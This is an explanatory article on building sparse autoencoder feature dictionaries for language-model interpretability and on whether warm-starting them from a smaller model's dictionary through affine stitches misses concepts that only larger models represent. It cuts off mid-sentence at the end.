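# Whether Warm-Started Feature Dictionaries Miss Concepts That Only Larger Models Represent

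## What is a feature dictionary, and what is a warm start?

A feature dictionary is a long list of directions that researchers use to read the internal state of a language model. As the model processes a text, it turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector of numbers. The dictionary splits that vector into a handful of parts that a person can often recognise, such as a mention of Belgium or the last comma in a list. Researchers usually build the dictionary by training a second, much simpler network called a sparse autoencoder. Every language model needs its own dictionary, and training one for a large model takes a lot of computation. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) reduced this computation by up to about half. They took a dictionary already trained on a smaller model, converted it to fit a larger one,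 and continued training from there, which is called a warm start. But the resulting dictionary may still describe only what the smaller model represents, and so miss concepts that only the larger model has.

### Activations and directions

Most current language models are transformers, networks built as a stack of layers. Each token travels up the stack as one running vector, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe it as a shared channel: every layer reads the vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back. Leaving out some rescaling steps,

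new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

where attention brings in information from other tokens and the MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the vector at a single position. The vector at one token and one layer is an activation. Its length is the model's width, which is 768 in GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers still use a great deal. Larger models are usually wider, so a dictionary for a small model does not even have the right shape for a large one.

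Single entries of an activation seldom mean much, so researchers look for directions instead. They assume that the model encodes a concept by adding some multiple of a fixed direction to the activation, which is called the linear representation hypothesis. But a 768-dimensional space has only 768 perpendicular directions, and even a small language model handles far more than 768 names, topics and grammatical patterns.

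Elhage, Hume and colleagues gave what is now the standard answer in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so a model can store many more concepts than it has dimensions if their directions can overlap slightly. This is the superposition hypothesis. Even random directions are nearly perpendicular. According to *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of artificial data for testing sparse autoencoders, random directions in D dimensions have a cosine similarity of order 1/√D, where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. In GPT-2 small, the similarity is about 0.04, or an angle of about 88 degrees.

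The drawback is interference, meaning that when one concept is present, every direction that overlaps with its direction picks up a faint false signal. Interference is less of a problem when each concept is absent from most tokens. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

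Superposition remains a hypothesis for real language models. Barez and colleagues point out that dictionary methods can find interpretable directions even where there is no superposition, so the success of these methods does not prove that superposition occurs.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation x, turns it into a much longer list z that is nearly all zeros, and rebuilds the activation from that list. In a simplified form of the notation that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, use, the two steps are:

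encoder: z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b)

decoder: x̂ = Dz + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b and c are learned offsets. If x has d entries and z has n, then E has n rows and D has n columns, with n much larger than d. Row i of E and column i of D make up latent i. The row is the pattern that activates the latent, and the column is the direction the latent adds to the rebuilt activation x̂. The largest dictionary that Gao and colleagues trained, on OpenAI's GPT-4, had 16 million latents.

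A case with two dimensions and five latents is small enough to work by hand. Suppose the five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon, 72 degrees apart, an arrangement that *Math for AI safety* (2026) uses to illustrate superposition. The first two are (1, 0) and (0.309, 0.951). E uses the same directions as D, and c is zero. If concepts 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, then x = (1.309, 0.951). Multiplying by E gives the scores 1.309, 1.309, −0.5, −1.618 and −0.5. The first two are too high by 0.309 because neighbouring directions interfere. An offset b of −0.309 on every latent removes this interference, ReLU sets the negative scores to zero, and z = (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). The decoder adds one unit of each of the first two directions and returns exactly the original x, (1.309, 0.951).

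The same settings work less well when only concept 1 is present, so that x = (1, 0). After the offset, only the first latent stays on, at 0.691, and the rebuilt vector is (0.691, 0). This vector points in the right direction but is 31% too short. With this encoder, no single offset works well for both inputs.

Training adjusts E, D, b and c over a very large number of activations so as to lower a loss:

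loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the L1 penalty, whose weight λ the researcher chooses. Without the penalty, the autoencoder could activate hundreds of latents for every token, and few of them would need to mean anything in particular. The penalty uses the sum of the latents' strengths as a proxy for the number of active latents, because the number itself changes in jumps and gives the training algorithm no slope to follow.

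The substitute has a side effect, shrinkage. Take one latent whose correct strength is 1. Training minimises (1 − z)² + λz, and the minimum lies at z = 1 − λ/2. With λ at 0.2 the latent settles at 0.9, and it reads too low every time it is on. (Designers also have to control the length of the decoder directions. Otherwise training could make z tiny and the directions long, which would escape the penalty without any gain in sparsity.)

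TopK removes the penalty, so the loss is the reconstruction error alone and no longer pushes the strengths of active latents towards zero. The encoder keeps the k largest scores and sets the rest to zero, which lets the researcher set the number of active latents directly. The drawback is that every token gets k latents, even though some tokens contain more features than others. Chen and colleagues used TopK for their warm-start training runs.

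### Explained variance and dead latents

Explained variance is the usual score for a finished dictionary. It is the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary reconstructs:

explained variance = 1 − (total squared error) / (total squared distance of the activations from their mean)

A dictionary that always returned the average activation would have an explained variance of zero. In the pentagon example, we can test the dictionary on ten activations, one for each concept alone and one for each pair of neighbouring concepts together. It reconstructs the pairs perfectly but reconstructs the single concepts as vectors that are too short, which gives an explained variance of 97.4%.

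A dictionary can have a high explained variance and still miss many rare concepts. If we delete latent 2 from the pentagon, the dictionary reconstructs the activation that held concepts 1 and 2 as concept 1 alone. On that token it loses 38% of the squared length and all of concept 2. But if concept 2 occurred on only one token in a thousand, explained variance would fall by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

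Another common measure of quality is the share of latents that are dead, meaning that they never or almost never activate. Gao and colleagues' threshold is no activation in 10 million tokens. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) used the same threshold for three dictionaries trained on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. About 2% of latents were dead in the dictionary with 1 million latents, 35% in the 4-million dictionary, and 65% in the 34-million dictionary. All three explained at least 65% of the variance.

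Barez and colleagues list poor initialisation among the causes of dead latents, because a latent that starts in a sparsely populated region of activation space receives hardly any training signal. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of latents died when they took no precautions. They reduced the share to 7% in their largest dictionary by initialising the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a second loss that trains dead latents on the remaining error.

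### Latents are not concepts

A latent is part of the dictionary and a concept is something the model represents, but the literature uses "feature" for both. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) separates the two, defining a latent as something the autoencoder has learned "rather than a feature of the data". Barez and colleagues usefully define a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that one can identify across different contexts. A concept need not have a human name.

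A dictionary's latents can fail to match the model's concepts in several ways. The simplest is that a concept has no latent. Claude 3 Sonnet can list all the boroughs of London, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them, even in their largest dictionary. Leask and colleagues compare two smaller dictionaries trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small. The one with 1,536 latents has a latent for the phrase "make sure", but the nearest latents in the one with 768 have a cosine similarity to it of only about 0.3. The 768-latent dictionary also reconstructs activations distinctly worse when the phrase occurs. Since both dictionaries were trained on the same model, the model represented the concept even though the smaller dictionary had no latent for it.

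A latent can also seem to represent a concept but fail to activate on some instances of it. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) examines a latent that seems to represent "starts with S". It stays off on the token "short", even though the model can spell the word, because a separate latent for "short" encodes the first letter there instead. One latent may also combine several concepts. Leask and colleagues decomposed a latent for Albert Einstein into parts that include science, fame and Germany.

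A dictionary can capture a concept without having a single latent for it. Templeton and colleagues note that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together pick out New York City. To search for missing concepts, researchers therefore have to first establish, by some means other than the dictionary, that the concept is in the model, and then check whether any latent or small group of latents captures it. For a larger-model-only concept, they also have to establish that the smaller model's activations do not contain it.

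### Warm start, cold start and anchoring

Training a dictionary from random weights is a cold start. A warm start begins from weights already trained on a related problem, in this case the weights of a dictionary for a smaller model.

The appeal of a warm start is that it saves computation. Gao and colleagues found that, at a fixed number of active latents, larger language models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and that larger dictionaries need more training data to converge. Templeton and colleagues thought their dictionaries probably fell orders of magnitude short of covering everything in Claude 3 Sonnet. They estimated that finding every concept in every layer would take much more computation than training the model did. If the small and large models share most of their concepts, relearning those concepts from scratch for each new model wastes computation.

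A warm start may cause anchoring, in which the starting weights have a lasting influence on the finished dictionary and keep out concepts that a cold start with the same resources would have found. A missing concept is not enough to show anchoring. Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries lacked many London boroughs even though they were not inherited from a smaller model. Testing for anchoring also takes several warm starts and several cold starts, because two cold starts that differ only in their random seed produce partly different dictionaries.

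Warm starts have had mixed results elsewhere. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an image classifier on half of a data set and then on all of it. It reached 51.7% accuracy on new images, compared with 56.2% for a network trained on all the data from a fresh start, though both fitted their training images equally well. Some warm-started networks matched the accuracy of fresh-started ones, but their final weights had little relation to their starting weights, and training them took about as long as starting fresh. Mallik, Janowski and colleagues (2026), in *When is Warmstarting Effective for Scaling Language Models?*, grow large language models from small ones. They shrink the inherited weights before training, partly to dampen "the dominance of base representations".

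Neither study involved sparse autoencoders. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) reports a more relevant experiment with a more encouraging result. A dictionary-learning algorithm that started from a trained TopK decoder needed about 5 rounds to reach a level of accuracy that took about 50 rounds from random weights, and both runs converged to the same optimum. But the decoder had been trained on the same problem, so the experiment did not test a warm start from one model to another.

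Three things determine whether a dictionary carried from a small language model to a large one suffers from anchoring. The first is whether the larger model represents any concepts that the smaller one doesn't. It might only represent the same concepts more precisely, in which case the inherited dictionary would have no new concepts to miss.

The second is whether the inherited latents stay where they began. If further training turns most of them to new directions, the small model's influence fades and there is little to worry about. If they stay, they may already have been right, as a correctly converted latent for Belgium would be. Chen and colleagues found that their inherited latents turned less during training than randomly started ones, and took this as a sign that the inherited latents had started close to their final positions. But latents might also stay because training could not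 easily escape a mediocre arrangement, and the amount of movement alone cannot distinguish the two explanations.

The third is whether the latents that stay crowd out the new concepts. A dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and under TopK only k of them can be active on any token, so old and new concepts compete for space. The competition may be mild, because some inherited latents will be dead or nearly useless on the larger model, and training could repurpose them. A designer could also add new latents alongside the inherited ones. Testing this would require training a warm-started and a cold-started dictionary of the same size on the same activations and comparing them concept by concept. No published study appears to have done this. Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of start mainly by explained variance, which would barely change if a few hundred rare concepts were missing.

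## How is a dictionary transferred from a small model to a larger one?

A dictionary trained on one language model does not work on another without a translation between the two models' activations. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) demonstrates this with five tiny transformers trained from different seeds. A dictionary from one of them had an explained variance below zero on the internal activations of the other four, so it did worse than always returning the average activation. The other models had the same directions in different coordinates, and rotating their activations with a single matrix brought the score to within 0.025 of what each model's own dictionary achieved.

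A rotation can only connect spaces of equal width, so Chen and colleagues connect a small model to a wider one with two stitches, which are affine maps (a matrix and an offset) from one model's activations to the other's. One stitch maps the larger model's activation into the small model's space, the small model's dictionary processes it, and the other stitch maps the result back. These steps combine into one ordinary sparse autoencoder for the larger model, and the autoencoder's weights are the warm start.

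### Choosing the layers

The stitches must connect two layers that hold similar information. Chen and colleagues fix a layer in the smaller model and score the larger model's layers against it with SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis). SVCCA takes both layers' activations on the same tokens and discards the directions in which they hardly vary, which are mostly noise. It then finds one direction in each model such that the activations along them are as correlated as possible. It repeats this for further pairs of directions, each uncorrelated with the earlier ones, and averages the correlations to get the score. A score of 1 would mean the main variation in each layer is a linear function of the main variation in the other.

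The highest-scoring layer pairs were layer 3 of Pythia 70M with layer 4 of Pythia 160M, layer 6 of GPT-2 small with layer 10 of GPT-2 medium, and layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B with layer 33 of Gemma 2 9B. (Pythia is a family of open research models, and Gemma is Google's open family. In their names, M and B give the number of parameters in millions or billions.) The two Pythia layers are at different relative depths, since layer 3 is halfway up a 6-layer model and layer 4 is a third of the way up a 12-layer one.

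This procedure picks the layer of the larger model that most resembles the smaller model. That makes sense if the aim is a good transfer, but the chosen layer may also have relatively few concepts that only the larger model represents. A dictionary for another layer would probably start from a worse initialization.

### Training the two stitches

Let x be the small model's activation at some token and y the larger model's activation at the same token. The stitches are

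up(x) = Ux + u

down(y) = Vy + v

For the Pythia pair, x has 512 entries and y has 768, so U has 768 rows and 512 columns, and V has 512 rows and 768 columns. Training adjusts both stitches together to lower

loss = ‖up(x) − y‖² + ‖down(y) − x‖² + α‖down(up(x)) − x‖² + α‖up(down(y)) − y‖²

where each term is an average over the entries of the vector. The two terms without α reward each stitch for predicting the other model's activation. The two terms with α are the inversion penalty, which rewards the stitches for undoing each other. Chen and colleagues tried several values of α and settled on 1.

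The inversion penalty, the last term of the loss, is the error that would remain even if the small model's dictionary were perfect. A perfect dictionary would return down(y) unchanged, so the transferred dictionary would output up(down(y)). The error generally cannot reach zero, because y has 768 entries and has to pass through a vector of 512. The most effective way to keep it low is to preserve the directions in which y varies most. A rare concept adds little variance, so the stitch can lose it with little increase in the penalty.

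Training used 180,000 samples from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages, with 512 tokens per sample (128 for Gemma) and two passes over the data. Because the loss compares activations rather than next-token predictions, training doesn't require backpropagation through either language model.

Chen and colleagues then tested the stitches by inserting them into running models and measuring the next-token loss, which is lower when a model gives the correct next token a higher probability.

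| Pair | Small model alone | Larger model alone | Small, then up into larger | Larger, down, then up into larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 3.29 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.66 |

When the lower half of GPT-2 small feeds into the upper half of GPT-2 medium, the combined model predicts about as well as GPT-2 small alone. Combining Pythia or Gemma models this way gives worse predictions than either original model.

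In both of the last two columns, the upper layers of Pythia 160M receive a vector that the same up stitch produced from 512 numbers. The loss was 3.99 when those numbers came from the small model and 3.29 when the down stitch produced them from the larger model's activations. The numbers from the larger model must therefore contain useful information that the small model's activations lack, at least in a form that the up stitch can pass on. The inversion penalty probably explains this, because it trains the down stitch to keep anything that helps rebuild y. So the small model's dictionary receives some information specific to the larger model from the start, though its latents were never trained on it.

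A close match between mapped and real activations does not guarantee that a model can use the mapped ones. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, fitted a linear map from Pythia 160M to Pythia 410M. The mapped activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to the real ones. Replacing the larger model's own activations with mapped ones reduced the share of questions it answered correctly from 8.8% to 0.3%, and correcting the length of the vectors raised it only to 0.8%. This is less worrying for a warm start, because the transferred dictionary only has to be a good starting point for training, and the larger model never has to compute with the dictionary's output.

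### Merging the stitches into the dictionary

The small model's autoencoder computes z = ReLU(E(x − c) + b) and x̂ = Dz + c. Replacing x with down(y), and sending the output through the up stitch, gives

z = ReLU(E(Vy + v − c) + b)

ŷ = U(Dz + c) + u

Everything inside the ReLU is an affine function of y, and everything after it is an affine function of z. So the matrices can be multiplied together once, in advance, and the result is a sparse autoencoder of the usual form, z = ReLU(E′(y − c′) + b′) and ŷ = D′z + c′, with

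E′ = EV

D′ = UD

c′ = Uc + u

b′ = b + E(down(up(c)) − c)

Chen and colleagues write the offsets slightly differently because their encoder does not subtract c, but the computation is the same. If the stitches undid each other perfectly, down(up(c)) would equal c and the encoder offset b would not change.

The number of latents stays the same, and latent i of the small dictionary becomes latent i of the new one. If latent 500 detected mentions of Belgium in the small model, the corresponding detector and direction in the larger model are row 500 of E′ and column 500 of D′. For a dictionary with 32,768 latents on the Pythia pair, E is 32,768 × 512 and E′ is 32,768 × 768.

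The offset u appears in c′ but not in D′. Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) explain why in *SAEVerbalizer*. A decoder direction d represents a change to an activation, from h to h + d. After mapping, the change is up(h + d) − up(h) = Ud, because the offset cancels.

The derivation also works for TopK and for JumpReLU, in which each latent has its own learned threshold, because the stitches change only what comes before and after the activation function. It requires a dictionary trained on unprocessed activations. OpenAI's published GPT-2 dictionaries normalise each activation first, which is not an affine operation, so Chen and colleagues trained their own.

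### How well the transferred dictionary works before training

The converted dictionary can run on the larger model immediately. The table compares each original dictionary on its own model with its converted version on the larger model. Unexplained variance is one minus explained variance, and added loss is the rise in next-token loss when the dictionary's reconstruction replaces the true activation.

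| Pair | Widths | Unexplained variance, original | Unexplained variance, transferred | Added loss, original | Added loss, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M to 160M | 512 and 768 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 2.16 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 768 and 1,024 | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B to 9B | 2,304 and 3,584 | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.85 |

These scores are better than random but far worse than those of a dictionary trained on the larger model. The conference version of the paper, *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (Chen, Merullo and colleagues, 2025), describes the representation spaces of small and large models as "highly similar". That description is generous, because the transfer leaves between 39% and 52% of the variance unexplained, but this does not show that the unexplained part consists of new concepts.

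Some of the damage seems to occur because the small model's dictionary receives a kind of input it never trained on. For Pythia, passing activations down and back up through the stitches raises the next-token loss by 0.15 (from 3.14 to 3.29), and the original dictionary adds 0.36 in its own model. These increases sum to about 0.5, but the transferred dictionary adds 2.16. For GPT-2, the sum is 0.12 and the actual increase is 0.96, while for Gemma the sum is 0.80 and the actual increase is 0.85. The comparison is rough because increases measured in different models do not strictly add up, but it suggests that the unfamiliar input causes most of the added loss in the Pythia and GPT-2 pairs. Further training on the larger model could fix much of that without learning any new concepts.

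### The rank limit

Chen and colleagues give a different partial explanation for the poor scores. All the input to the transferred dictionary passes through a vector whose length equals the small model's width, and so does all its output. E′ and D′ therefore have a rank no higher than that width.

A toy case makes the consequence visible. Suppose the small model has two dimensions, with mentions of Belgium on the first axis and the last comma in a list on the second. Its dictionary has one latent for each. The larger model has three dimensions. It keeps those two concepts where they were and represents irony on the third axis. The natural stitches are

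up(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, x₂, 0)

down(y₁, y₂, y₃) = (y₁, y₂)

An ironic mention of Belgium has the activation (1, 0, 1). The down stitch turns it into (1, 0), the Belgium latent activates at strength 1, and the up stitch returns (1, 0, 0), which no longer includes the irony. On an ironic token unrelated to Belgium, (0, 0, 1), neither latent activates. Adding more latents to the small dictionary would not help, because every row of E′ would still end in a zero.

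However, new concepts rarely lie entirely along the missing dimensions. Suppose the larger model represented irony along (0.6, 0, 0.8) instead. The down stitch would map this to (0.6, 0). The dictionary would then detect irony, but it would assign it to the wrong latent and register it as a weak mention of Belgium.

The transferred dictionary can read and write 512 of the larger model's 768 dimensions in the Pythia pair, 768 of 1,024 in the GPT-2 pair, and 2,304 of 3,584 in the Gemma pair. If the down stitch works like a plain projection, a randomly chosen direction in Pythia 160M has on average two thirds of its squared length within the dimensions the dictionary can read. So most concepts that only the larger model represents should resemble the tilted version of irony more than the one on the third axis, and would activate some inherited latents weakly and misleadingly.

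The rank limit cannot fully explain the poor scores. Gemma's dictionary can use the smallest share of the larger model's dimensions, 64%, but it leaves less variance unexplained than Pythia's. Models of equal width provide better evidence, because the limit does not apply to them. In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) fitted affine maps between Qwen3-1.7B and two larger models from the same family. Qwen3-30B-A3B has the same width as the 1.7B model (2,048), while Qwen3-8B is twice as wide (4,096), according to *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release of sparse autoencoders for these models. Mapping the 30B model's activations down and back up still lost 31% of the variance, compared with 42% for the 8B model.

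A square matrix can preserve all of its input, so width did not cause the loss in the 30B model. The more likely cause is that Vitenko trained each map to predict one model's activations from the other's, with no inversion penalty. Maps fitted this way lose whatever the smaller model's activations do not linearly predict. That would include any concepts that only the larger model represents, as well as shared concepts that the two models encode in ways no affine map can relate. The inversion penalty of Chen and colleagues works against this loss, but it cannot remove the rank limit.

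The rank limit holds at the start of training but may not last. In the earlier example, the ironic mention of Belgium has activation (1, 0, 1) and reconstruction (1, 0, 0), so the error is (0, 0, 1). Gradient descent moves the decoder direction of every active latent towards the error, so a small step might change the Belgium direction from (1, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0.1). The decoder can then produce output along the third axis. The encoder starts to change one step later, because its update depends on the overlap between the decoder direction and the error, and that overlap was zero at first.

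So the architecture does not confine the dictionary to the small model's dimensions. But being able to write to the third axis does not ensure that irony ever gets its own latent. In the toy dictionary, the Belgium latent has only gained a small irony component.

### How much computation the warm start saves

Chen and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries for Pythia 160M from warm and cold starts, with sizes from 4,096 to 65,536 latents. They counted the floating-point operations (FLOPs, a measure of computation) needed to reach given levels of explained variance. Warm starts needed 30% to 50% fewer FLOPs to reach about 90% explained variance, even counting those used to train the stitch. For small dictionaries, training the stitch took more computation than the warm start saved.

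Fully training a dictionary with 32,768 latents required an estimated 1.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs on Pythia 160M and 8.2 × 10¹⁶ on Pythia 70M. The stitch required 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs, about 1% of the Pythia 160M run.

The 30–50% saving assumes that the small model's dictionary already exists. Half of the 1.2 × 10¹⁷ needed for the larger dictionary is 6 × 10¹⁶, which is less than the 8.2 × 10¹⁶ needed for the small one. Training a dictionary for Pythia 70M only to speed up training one for Pythia 160M would therefore use more compute than it saves. The method makes sense for someone who wants dictionaries for both models, which is the case Chen and colleagues have in mind. If the same percentages held for a full run, the total compute for both dictionaries would fall by about 18% to 30%. A much smaller source model would increase the net saving, since the compute needed to train a dictionary of a given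 size is roughly proportional to the model's width, but the stitches might then fit less well.

The absolute figures also need some caution. A full run is supposed to cover 4 billion tokens, and a dictionary of this size needs about 2.5 × 10⁸ FLOPs per token, or roughly 10¹⁸ in total. Either the number of tokens or the number of FLOPs seems to be wrong by a factor of about eight. This should not affect the percentages much, because a training step uses the same compute from either start and the stitch is a small part of the total.

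The estimates leave out collecting activations, which is necessary with or without a warm start. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) notes that training at scale can require several terabytes of stored activations. Pythia 160M's activations for four billion tokens would take up about 6 terabytes at two bytes per number. The stitch needs activations from both models, but only for about 92 million tokens, or roughly 240 gigabytes.

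The cold-started runs may also have been slower than they needed to be. To keep the FLOP estimates simple, Chen and colleagues left out the auxiliary loss that Gao and colleagues had used to revive dead latents. The warm-started runs lacked it too, so the comparison was even, but a well-tuned cold start might narrow the gap. (Or it might not: the warm starts inherited extra dead latents, and so might have gained even more from the auxiliary loss.)

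A warm start saves computation only because the researcher can stop training sooner. Explained variance reaches its target early because the inherited latents already cover the common concepts. Stopping at that point leaves less training for rare concepts that the small model lacks, which may also be hard to learn if few latents are free. Running the warm start for as long as a cold start would give these concepts more training, but it would save no computation.

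### Larger models and other families

The evidence for the saving comes from small models. Chen and colleagues trained warm-started dictionaries only for Pythia 160M and GPT-2 medium, which has about 350 million parameters. For Gemma 2 9B, they evaluated the converted dictionary without training it further. No later study appears to have repeated the warm start on a larger model.

All three pairs also came from a single family and used the same tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens). This makes it easy to pair up activations, because each token is the same piece of text in both models. The stitches were trained on ordinary web text, without special tokens such as the markers between chat turns. When Chen and colleagues tried to transfer steering vectors (directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its activations), the ones for following formatting instructions in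 chat models worked poorly. They suspect that the missing chat markers were the cause. Dictionaries for chat models, which are the models most people would want to interpret, could have the same problem.

Other researchers have since used affine maps to transfer single directions into much larger models, but not to initialize a dictionary for training. Meng and colleagues mapped decoder directions from Gemma 3 1B and 4B into Gemma 3 27B, where a fine-tuned copy of the larger model described each direction in words. Vitenko took a steering vector that shortens the reasoning of Qwen3-1.7B and mapped it into models of up to 235 billion parameters. The mapped vector shortened their output by 30% to 35%, while random directions sent through the same maps lengthened it.

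However, mapped directions do not always work as well as native ones. Vitenko also built a simpler steering vector in both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B by comparing average activations. In the 8B model, the native vector saved 26.7% of tokens, while the one mapped from Qwen3-1.7B saved 22.0%.

A feature's meaning can also change in the transfer. *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes using a linear map to transfer 45 decoder directions from Qwen2.5-7B to Gemma 3 27B, a model from a different family. A separate tool for each model then explained the directions in words. The explanations mostly agreed, but one direction's explanation changed from food preparation in Qwen to mushroom preparation in Gemma.

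In a University of Bologna master's thesis, *Investigating Mechanistic Interpretability in Large Language Models Through Model Stitching Across Architectures*, Tedeschini joined halves of models from the Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. These cross-family hybrids lost about as much performance as hybrids within a family. This suggests that stitching may not require models from the same family, although the thesis did not test warm-started dictionaries. Its plots also show that stitched activations form clusters separate from the receiving model's own activations, even for the same tokens.

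A working hybrid stitched together from two models does not prove that they represent the same things. *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* raises this objection to stitching in general, based on the observation that models tend to learn different shortcuts from their data.

The most directly relevant result on concepts that only larger models represent comes from a natural language autoencoder rather than a feature dictionary. Vitenko trained it on Qwen3-1.7B, using one model to describe an activation in text and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Affine maps then let the same autoencoder read activations from the 8B and 30B models, much as the stitches let a small model's dictionary run on a larger model. To see whether the descriptions captured anything specific to the larger model, Vitenko looked at about 960 points in reasoning texts where the small and large models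 differed in how likely they were to start doubting their work. The descriptions differed in the same direction only slightly more often than chance, with rank correlations between 0.07 and 0.19. They mostly described the text that both models had read. The autoencoder had no further training on the larger model, so the result applies only to a warm-started dictionary before it receives that training.

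## Do larger models represent concepts that smaller models lack?

There are two reasons to expect a larger model to represent concepts that a smaller one lacks. First, it is usually wider, and the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues dropped features when they had too few dimensions to represent them all. Second, it predicts text better, so it must compute something that the smaller model doesn't, though this could just be extra precision. The studies so far suggest that larger and smaller models share a substantial set of concepts and differ in others. None of them gives a reliable list of concepts found only in the larger of two models from the same family.

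### What models of different sizes share

In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) compared dictionaries trained separately on different models. They paired each latent in one dictionary with the latent in the other whose activations on the same tokens correlated with it most strongly. They removed pairs that mostly responded to punctuation or padding, pairs whose top five tokens had no word in common, and pairs in which several latents shared a partner. Then they applied SVCCA to the decoder directions of the remaining pairs to see whether the two sets of directions were arranged alike.

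For layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, the score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairs. A stricter measure, which compares the distances between latents, gave only 0.195, though random pairs scored close to zero. Latents on a single theme also matched well. Between Pythia 70M and 160M, 24 pairs of latents about emotions scored 0.83, compared with 0.15 when shuffled.

These scores describe only the pairs that passed the filters, typically about 20% of the total. The other 80% might include concepts that only one model represents, but they also include punctuation latents and concepts that the two dictionaries divided up differently. Lan and colleagues leave the explanation open. Their sample was also small, at 22,500 tokens for the Gemma models, so a concept that occurs once in 100,000 tokens would probably not have appeared. The study is good evidence that shared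 concepts are arranged similarly in both models, but it does not measure what fraction of concepts the models share.

Other comparisons have the same limitation. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) found that Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B arrange emotions in almost the same way, with a correlation of 0.919 between their patterns of distances. But the comparison started from a list of familiar emotions, so it could not reveal concepts missing from that list.

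Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, trained dictionaries at seven points during the training of Pythia 160M and 410M. They found 51 latents in the smaller model and 49 in the larger one that kept a recognisable activation pattern through most of training. Removing all of these latents raised the next-token loss by 0.90 in the smaller model and 0.52 in the larger one, while removing a similar number of broad but less persistent latents raised it by 0.57 and 0.14. The two models seem to have a similar-sized core of persistent latents, but Stecher and colleagues did not match the latents of one model to those of the other. They also counted only latents that activated on at least 0.5% of tokens, so a rare concept could not have qualified in either model.

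Matching latents by their descriptions is even less reliable. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) pairs a Gemma 2 2B latent for economic inequality and socio-political commentary with a latent for legal terminology and tax liability in the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, as an example of a shared concept. Few people would call these the same concept, although both concern public affairs.

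### Do models become more alike as they grow?

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed a much stronger view of shared structure, the Platonic representation hypothesis. It holds that models converge on a common representation of the world as they become more capable, even if one learns from text and another from images. Their evidence was that language models and vision models arranged captions and the matching images more similarly as they grew.

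*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) argues that part of this trend is an artefact. Many similarity measures give wide models a high score even if the models are unrelated, because some directions in a wide space will line up by chance when there are few examples. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, which favours deeper models because they have more layers to try.

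To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues repeated the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers, with the captions shuffled so they no longer matched the images. They rescaled each real score so that zero meant no better than the shuffled data. Across 204 pairs of language and vision models, they measured how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's ability. For CKA (centred kernel alignment), which compares the arrangement of all examples at once, the correction lowered the correlation from 0.86 to 0.45. For a measure of how many of an example's ten nearest neighbours the two models share, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They concluded that models converge on which examples are close to each other but not on the overall arrangement.

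This conclusion is disputed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correction can remove a real trend when it is applied to the best match over many layers. For the LLaMA-1 models, it changed a correlation from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues compared fixed layers instead, similarity still increased with model size. They consider it an open question whether the overall arrangement converges.

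Whichever side is right, convergence would suggest that a small model lacks some of a large model's concepts. If capable models resemble each other more than weak ones do, they must share something that the weak ones represent poorly or not at all.

The neighbour test is also rather coarse, because ten neighbours out of about 1,000 examples are roughly the closest 1%. Koepke and colleagues found that agreement collapses on larger sets of examples if the number of neighbours stays at ten. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of this to the test becoming finer, since the ten nearest neighbours are closer together in a larger set. Two models may therefore both place captions about dogs near each other but differ in which breeds they place closest. A concept that only the larger model represents would probably show up in such fine distinctions.

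### Which of the small model's concepts survive the transfer?

The affine stitches between models provide evidence about individual latents. Chen and colleagues compared each latent of GPT-2 small with its transferred version in GPT-2 medium. At every token, they calculated

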